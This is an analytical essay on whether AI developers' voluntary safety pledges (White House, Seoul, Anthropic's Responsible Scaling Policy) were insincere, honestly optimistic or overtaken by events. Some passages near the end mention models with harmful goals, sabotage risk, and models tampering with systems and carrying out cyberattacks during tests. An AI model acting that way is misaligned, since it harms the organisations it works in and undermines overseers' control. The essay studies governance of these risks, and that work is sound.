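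Companies in that position might welcome a law that bound them both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar situation as a game between a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it. In some cases, minimum safety standards leave both companies better off and the technology safer, so both would favor the rule. In others, a weak standard leads the first company to cut its safety investment to the legal minimum, below what it would have chosen without any rule. The two companies are partners that share profits, so the result applies to rivals only by analogy.

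*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest published model of safety pledges. In the model, two teams race to develop a technology. Working safely costs more and takes longer, while cutting corners risks a disaster that wipes out the gains. Suppose a team that cuts corners moves 1.5 times as fast. When the chance of disaster is between a third and about 78%, the teams are better off collectively if they work safely, but competition favours cutting corners.

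Before racing, the teams may agree to work safely. Some agree and then cut corners, as Alder would. Their partners can punish them by slowing them down, but this slows the punishers too. When punishment slows the punisher only a little and the cheat a lot, most teams in the dilemma range keep their agreements. When it slows both equally, some cheats survive, which means *K* is too low in the terms used above.

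Han and colleagues assume that a pledge takes effect only if both sides agree, and that somebody can punish a violation. Safety frameworks usually lack both features, so cheating should be easier in practice than in their model. The teams in the model copy whichever strategies have been succeeding instead of planning ahead, and cheating spreads through imitation. Companies that modelled their frameworks on a successful rival's could likewise end up with promises they won't keep, without anyone intending to mislead.

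### Five ways to tell the explanations apart

People who disagree about a company's motives can point to the same revision. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended version 3.0 by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer, which is Cedar's explanation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Her comments, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, come closer to describing Alder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says more generally that outsiders struggle to distinguish adaptation from weakening when a developer publishes no changelog or reasons. Based on the model, five kinds of evidence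 could help.

**Timing.** Alder has no reason to drop its promise early, because the promise costs nothing until it comes due and Alder might never have to pay the 20 for breaking it. If underbidding is deliberate, then, a commitment should weaken just as the cost arrives. Beech may learn the true cost much earlier, while preparing its safeguards. If it is still acting in good faith, it will tell people then, but if it follows only its own interest, it will wait as Alder does. Cedar revises after something changes outside the company, whether or not one of its models is near a threshold. Late weakening is therefore only modest evidence of underbidding. The test also misses a developer that avoids the cost by deciding its model has not reached the threshold, since the commitment's text then stays the same.

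A developer that deliberately underbid will weaken the commitments that have become expensive to keep and leave the cheap ones alone. Honest developers should misjudge costs in both directions, so they should strengthen some commitments when safeguards prove easier than they feared. However, the developers that promised most will tend to be those that underestimated the cost (the winner's curse), so their commitments may mostly weaken even if they were made honestly. If a change in circumstances is the reason, only the commitments it affected should weaken, and they should recover if it reverses.

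Whether frameworks appear to be getting stronger or weaker depends on what counts as a change. Zhu traced each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and recorded whether it had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Weakenings, removals and moves made up 75% of the changes to existing commitments, but only 48% of all changes when newly added commitments are included. A developer that adds ten reporting duties and deletes a promise to pause has strengthened its framework by one count and severely weakened it by another, so the test has to consider how much the developer would give up to keep each commitment.

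The most direct evidence would show what a developer expected when it made the promise. Internal cost estimates would be ideal, but outsiders rarely see them. Preparation is easier to observe. Beech has reason to hire security staff and build safeguards in advance because it plans to keep its promise. Alder would be wasting its money if it did the same.

Warnings in the text are harder to interpret. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for Anthropic's 2026 revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always said the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself. In the model's terms, such a clause lowers *K*, because the company can point to it later, while *B* stays high if most readers overlook it. But a company that planned to deceive people would have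 little reason to publish the warning. A LessWrong commenter on Karnofsky's post quoted an earlier essay's warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, but foreseeing that a promise may fail is different from planning to break it.

A company's position can also change because its staff changes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. A promise may therefore have been sincere when it was written, even if the people who later dropped it never believed in it.

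Vermont's contractors skewed their bids by raising prices on the items they expected to grow. An underbidding developer can do something similar with its wording. Suppose a developer gains 30 from a strongly worded promise but loses 20 if it breaks it, while a vague promise gains it 15 and can't be broken. If a condition has a 90% chance of arising, Alder expects to gain 12 from strong wording and 15 from vague wording, so it writes "may". If the chance is 10%, it expects to gain 28 from strong wording, so it writes "must". Beech expects to lose only 15 by keeping a strong promise if the condition arises, so it prefers strong wording in both cases.

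This pattern can have an innocent cause, because the gravest dangers are often the most distant and a careful developer may save its firmest language for them. A fairer test would compare a near danger with a distant one of similar severity.

**Keeping the benefit.** Alder profits because it still has the 30 after dropping the promise, so it has reason to announce the change quietly and keep advertising its caution. A developer that had made an honest mistake would be more likely to say so plainly and offer something in return, such as outside audits. A developer that blamed its rivals should be able to say what they would have to do for it to restore the promise. The test concerns the developer's own conduct because a government may leave its rules unchanged even after a frank announcement.

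Zhu considers two reasons why changes might go unmentioned. Specialised staff may not notice changes outside their own area, or organisations may describe themselves favourably to outsiders. Only the second explains why weakenings would go unmentioned more often than improvements, which is the pattern he finds. He still declines to infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be keen on the new measures.

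| Evidence | Deliberate underbidding | Honest optimism | Changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Weakening as the cost falls due | Weakening when the developer learns the cost, often during preparation | Weakening after an outside event, even if no threshold is near |
| Direction | Costly commitments weaken and cheap ones stay | Mostly weakening, with some strengthening where costs prove low | Changes follow the event and reverse if it does |
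| Foreknowledge | Signs that the developer expected to drop the promise, and little preparation | Low cost estimates and real preparation | Estimates that were reasonable at the time, or an open warning about the event |
| Skew | Strong words mainly for remote conditions | Strong words for near and remote conditions alike | No particular pattern |
| Benefit after revision | The developer plays down the change and keeps claiming credit | The developer admits the mistake and offers a substitute | The developer names the event and what would restore the promise |

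## The White House and Seoul pledges, 2023 to 2026

A company can rewrite its own safety framework but not a pledge that a government has published. If the pledge proves too burdensome, the company can fall short of it or interpret it loosely. Comparing what companies signed with what they did afterwards helps show whether they treated these pledges as low bids.

### What the companies promised

President Biden announced the first pledges on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments:

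- to have staff and outside experts probe their models for dangers (red-teaming)
- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect the weights of unreleased models
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
- to report publicly what their models can and cannot do
- to research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
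- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

None of these pledges had a deadline. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) gives only an end point, stating that the companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

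The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action" and promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation. But no American law was close. Mondaq's *AI leaders commit to White House supported guidelines* described US legislators as still gathering information, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The pledges therefore probably did not prevent a US law in 2023, though they may have reduced the pressure to pass one later.

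The lawyers Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), in *Biden administration secures commitment*, thought the pledges probably could not be enforced directly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed to an indirect route through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public and has treated some broken public promises as deception.

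The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were more specific. In its safety framework, due by the February 2025 summit, each company had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would keep its models below them, and state what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

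The same text also lets companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", provided that they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company may revise even that promise if it publishes its reasons. Such a revision would not count as renegotiation under Guasch's definition, which excludes changes that a contract provides for.

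By then, there was a prospect of more regulation than in 2023. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Britain's new Labour government had signalled by September 2024 that it would introduce binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

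In August 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reported the first comprehensive check on all 16 signatories. The researchers used the pledge's own words to turn its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One was whether a company limited access to model weights to staff who needed it for their jobs. They then looked for evidence of each indicator in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

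The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

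Companies scored lowest, on average, on protecting model weights. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another because Palantir gets zero in one version and full marks in the other. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every danger the pledge named.

Watermarking had the highest average, at 92%, but many companies earned full marks because they made no audio or images to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

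All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Deliberate underbidding would produce a pattern like this, because companies would keep the easy promises and neglect the rest.

However, the scores cannot establish that, because they measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might withhold details that could help thieves. Some commitments also made little sense for some of the companies that signed them. For example, companies that mostly do not develop models had promised to protect model weights.

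The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers trace much of this uncertainty to a gap in the pledges' design. The White House gave nobody the job of monitoring whether companies fulfilled them or of informing the public, so companies assessed themselves. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems.

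The vague wording made such claims hard to refute. For example, the pledge commits companies to "protecting children" but does not say what counts as doing so. In the earlier model, *K*, which is what a company loses by breaking a promise, is low when nobody can show that it has broken the promise. A company could also fall short of the pledge without deciding to if nobody inside it had the job of checking.

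### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it required companies to produce a document by a set date. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. METR (2025) counted twelve published policies in March, including a draft from xAI, which finished its framework in August. The table combines that count with the December 2025 version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

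| Status | First sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft by March 2025, final version in August | xAI | |
| Related document, but no full framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

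The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added companies to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The first sixteen signatories had almost nine months to meet it.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that, as of 3 June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published safety frameworks. Both were still building advanced models. In July, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release in June. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it if a danger emerges later. A framework would therefore be most useful before such a release.

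Honest optimism is a poor explanation for these gaps. A company might badly misjudge the consequences of pausing, but the work of writing a document is much easier to foresee, and a dozen other signatories wrote one. A company that had fallen behind might innocently have thought it had nothing to write about, because the Seoul text covers only "frontier" models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That defence is weaker for Z.ai, and in any case the companies had agreed to publish a framework by the deadline whether or not they were leading the field.

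The companies that did publish frameworks had not necessarily done everything they promised. The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has passed a threshold. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025, found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. It calculated that a company that adopted all its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's index includes five American signatories. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. The institute based Anthropic's rating on the company's own answer to a survey.

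The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some cited what competitors might do. The Seoul pledge has no exception for competitors' actions. The companies could rely on the clause that lets their approaches evolve, but only if they published their reasons.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded within days of the deadline that most of the sixteen had fallen short. In Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), Jimmy Pham urged governments and civil society to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they did not keep. This comes close to accusing the companies of lowballing, but it concerns what they gained and failed to do, not what they had planned.

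### After the change of US administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' pledges did not depend on it. The pledges continue, under their own terms, until regulations replace them, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that nobody undid them.

It was less clear whether the companies still felt bound. FedScoop asked all sixteen around the time of the change of administration. Inflection and Scale AI said they would keep their commitments, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company can decline to comment without withdrawing, and it faces no consequences for doing so when no official is checking.

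The new administration later showed more interest in oversight. By May 2026 it was considering an order to vet new models before release, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). That September it obtained a pledge from six companies, all of which except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The White House accepted these new promises although it had never set up a way to check the old ones.

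### What the pledges achieved

Officials and signatories have defended the pledges. A year after the 2023 commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recalled that Biden had called them "real" and "concrete", but found the companies' adherence patchy. Britain's technology department described the Seoul commitments as a "historic first" in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the company's progress and reaffirmed its earlier promises.

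The growth in published frameworks is better evidence than any of these statements. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies' policies, and by March 2025 METR had nine more to add. Some of those companies might have written a framework anyway, but a shared deadline probably hurried them. But publishing a framework is easier than obeying it, so this growth is only weak evidence of whether the companies would stop work when a threshold required it.

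Governments also gained some access to models. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to let officials test models before release. Computer Weekly cites a report that three of them had not yet done so by late April 2024. By June, Haven writes, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, while OpenAI had shared models after launch and its position on earlier access was unclear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Because the companies delivered late but at least partly, their pledge looks more like honest optimism than a promise they never meant to keep.

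In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed a similar agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. Because of it, they were the only signatories to receive the White House study's point for sharing information with government. But the full agreement is not public, and Haven notes that the announcement included nothing about what would happen if a company ignored the test results.

The pledges may matter most as drafts for later law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation now uses companies' frameworks as a reference. A company that published a framework because of the Seoul pledge may therefore have helped write rules it cannot later revise alone.

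## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic alone writes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it revised eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. For most of that period, the policy contained a promise to stop work if safeguards were not ready.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals go ahead without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency" |
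| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | "not to train or deploy" dangerous models, though interim measures may do in some cases | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause; of its strictest safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
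| 3.4, July 2026 | "would strongly consider pausing" | As in version 3.0 |

### How the pause would have worked

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

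Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. The company aimed for its tests to trigger a warning while a model would still have to grow sixfold to reach the real danger. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still fall short of the danger.

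After a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if the security measures for the next level were already in place. Otherwise it had to stop training and find out whether the test had been too sensitive. If so, it would write better tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay on hold until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

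Anthropic acknowledged that the promise could be hard to keep. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It also warned that meeting the requirements for higher levels might take technical breakthroughs. A company that planned to drop the promise could have written the same things, but they would have made dropping it more embarrassing.

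In October 2024 Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 2.0 nevertheless loosened the company's obligations. If it could not meet a standard immediately, it could sometimes use interim measures instead of pausing. It could wait six months between rounds of testing, and it no longer had to keep the sixfold margin. Early signs that a model could operate on its own now led to more testing instead of stronger safeguards.

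Some of these changes followed lapses that Anthropic reported itself. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold margin. The lapses were small, and an underbidder would have had little reason to publicise them. But Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing margin by loosening the rules. It argued that testing every three months had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

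Version 1.0 had also committed Anthropic to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped this commitment in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. Two months later it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, roughly when the definition would have been due. Anthropic had done part of what it promised, since the March revision added a threshold for weapons development and more detail on the safeguards that models beyond ASL-3 would need.

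These revisions left the promise to pause in place. In version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, and the policy still required pauses in training.

### What rivals could excuse

Version 1.0 allowed "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help prevent it. Even then, the company would act only in consultation with governments. A competitor's carelessness did not justify loosening the restrictions. In a footnote on measuring a model's danger, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

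The competitor clause in version 2.0 was much broader. As Williams and Freund quote it, the clause covered any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

Suppose a rival is about to release a model that can help amateurs make pathogens, with only a weak filter to stop them. Anthropic is holding back a similar model because its own filter isn't ready. Under version 1.0, Anthropic has to keep waiting, because the exception is meant for cases like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, not a careless company. Under version 2.0, it could decide to release the model.

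Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments in the old policy were conditional in principle. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also points to the old policy's warning that it might change. Both descriptions fit version 2.0 better than version 1.0. Under version 1.0, which was in force for the first thirteen months, the promise was close to unconditional as far as ordinary competitors were concerned. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks during that period.

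The change was hard to notice in Anthropic's public descriptions of the policy. The executive summary of version 2.0 contains the categorical commitment not to train or deploy, while the exception is in a footnote. The changelog, which Anthropic reprinted in version 3.0, describes eleven notable changes made in October 2024, but not the broader competitor clause. Williams and Freund write that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

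### Security against theft

A promise to pause until safeguards are ready also becomes easier to keep if the safeguards become less demanding. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to ASL-3 security that would make criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to steal a model's weights, and would make theft expensive for states.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 excluded every sophisticated insider and every state-compromised insider.

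Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said that a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely to lead to this than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but little of it depended on anything the company had learned that May. Anthropic might have changed the standard because it noticed, while preparing to apply it, that the rule was badly drafted, or because it could not meet the old wording in time. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company has not published an assessment of its security against the old wording.

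Anthropic kept the larger part of this promise. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It then applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model had reached the threshold. It could have used that uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

The old policy's next, more demanding standard would have required Anthropic to protect more dangerous models at something like SL4 on the scale that RAND, a research organisation, uses to grade the security of model weights. The scale runs to SL5, and Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Version 3.0 includes this level only among "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", for models that could help experts create new biological weapons or greatly speed up AI research. For the first kind,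 Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises to run research projects to find better security and to monitor its own AI development more closely.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The main reason given by Jared Kaplan and in the new policy was the collective action problem described earlier, in which a developer that stops alone falls behind. Yet Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it was preparing for a likely future. Its explanation therefore differs somewhat from that of Cedar in the earlier example, which abandoned its promise after its rivals had pushed ahead. The existing competitor clause would also have covered a case where rivals had pushed ahead.

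Williams and Freund explain why the company might not have wanted to rely on that clause. To invoke it, Anthropic would have had to argue that its model added little to the risk others were already creating, and it would have had an incentive to argue this even when it was untrue. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. This could mislead the public about the danger.

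Unclear test results made that temptation more serious. In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, the announcement of the change, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests were not enough to show the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

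Anthropic's other main reason was that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it does not show that Anthropic couldn't have achieved SL4, which it also turned into a recommendation. The company added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the later levels loosely, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

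The announcement is also some of the best public evidence of what Anthropic expected when it made the promise. The company wrote that it had recognised at the time that some of the later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to put in place alone. It had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate a response. Instead, it wrote, policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

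If that account is right, Anthropic misjudged governments more than the cost of safeguards. But version 1.0 already required a pause if safeguards were not ready. If no help came, a sincere company in Anthropic's position would have expected to stop, and an underbidder would have expected to rewrite the policy. Anthropic's account, given in hindsight, is compatible with either expectation.

Karnofsky writes in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one benefit he hoped for was that governments would turn common industry practices into rules, and that this did not require commitments to be "ironclad". He was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, so his hopes are weak evidence of what its leaders intended.

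The timing is consistent with Anthropic renegotiating a commitment just before it became burdensome. The old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. This case had to set out the main risks from a model with harmful goals and how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. It kept only a higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer required an affirmative case for those models either.

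In Anthropic's defense, it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which covered some of what an affirmative case would. It also announced the end of the promise openly, before it had to decide whether any model required a pause. It could have waited and quietly declared each new model to be just below the threshold.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 kept the existing ASL-3 protections and added two kinds of document. The first is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term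 Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission.

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". By April the company had met two of them, one of which was to launch the security research projects. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier merely because it cannot meet it. This rule is useful because the company can revise the policy alone, but it is also only a statement of intent.

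Anthropic also still has a duty to delay, set out in an appendix, in two situations. In the first, it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. It must then delay until it matches their safeguards. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

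The two duties leave a large gap. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic is neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals, so it has no duty to delay. A race is also most dangerous in this situation. Williams and Freund observe that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not follow. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about competitors is unclear, Anthropic now proceeds by default instead of waiting, as it would have under the old policy.

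The appendix specifies what rivals would have to do for Anthropic's duty to pause to return, as one would expect if its real objection was to stopping alone. But the condition is hard to meet, because one company near the frontier can prevent it.

### The argument over version 3.0

Mowshowitz wrote that after the change "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and that people would have to decide whether to trust Anthropic's leaders. He accepted that the company had technically reserved the right to revise the policy, and he thought ending the experiment was better than pretending it worked. But he regretted that Anthropic had given up a useful kind of promise. Such promises were only softly binding, but the company had treated breaking them as a serious matter.

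A broader attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, in a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also cited the decision to drop the promise to pause, and the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The number shows how much trust the company had lost with some of its audience, but it is not evidence of what Anthropic intended in 2023.

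Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act, and doubted that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

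Their view became more positive as they studied the policy. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the competitor clause when the time came to pause, which would give it an incentive to play down risks. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice.

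They also gave weight to the substitutes. No other leading developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead with its models, including the ones it used only internally. The Roadmap set concrete near-term goals, whereas the old policy had never clearly defined its higher standards. Anthropic also had not lowered any existing safeguard.

Their argument is strongest if Anthropic would never have paused, which they already thought likely, because then the public lost little protection and gained information. It is weaker if the promise made a pause even somewhat more likely, because someone who learns from a Risk Report that a model is dangerous may be unable to stop its release. The argument also doesn't excuse the earlier promise. If outsiders could see that Anthropic was unlikely to keep it, the company's leaders presumably could too, at least by the end.

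Williams and Freund had other complaints that the third option does not answer. They thought Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. They also argued that if one company cannot solve the problem alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. It has since done more of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, the company's chief executive calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI (Amodei 2026).

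### The policy after February 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause when the appendix did not require it to. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic required itself to disclose each redaction in its public reports, as it had already done in the previous report. It also stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Instead, at least 200 employees would see them, and the rest would get a version with minimal redactions.

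The threshold for automated AI research changed most. Under version 3.4, it is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed progress up further. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more computing power normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

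This definition excludes a case that an earlier reader might have counted. If progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools, but the tools keep it at its usual pace, the model has not reached the threshold, even though the tools are making a dramatic difference. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

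Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed the changes to both thresholds near the beginning. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

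Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended share prospectus of 10 November, in which Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

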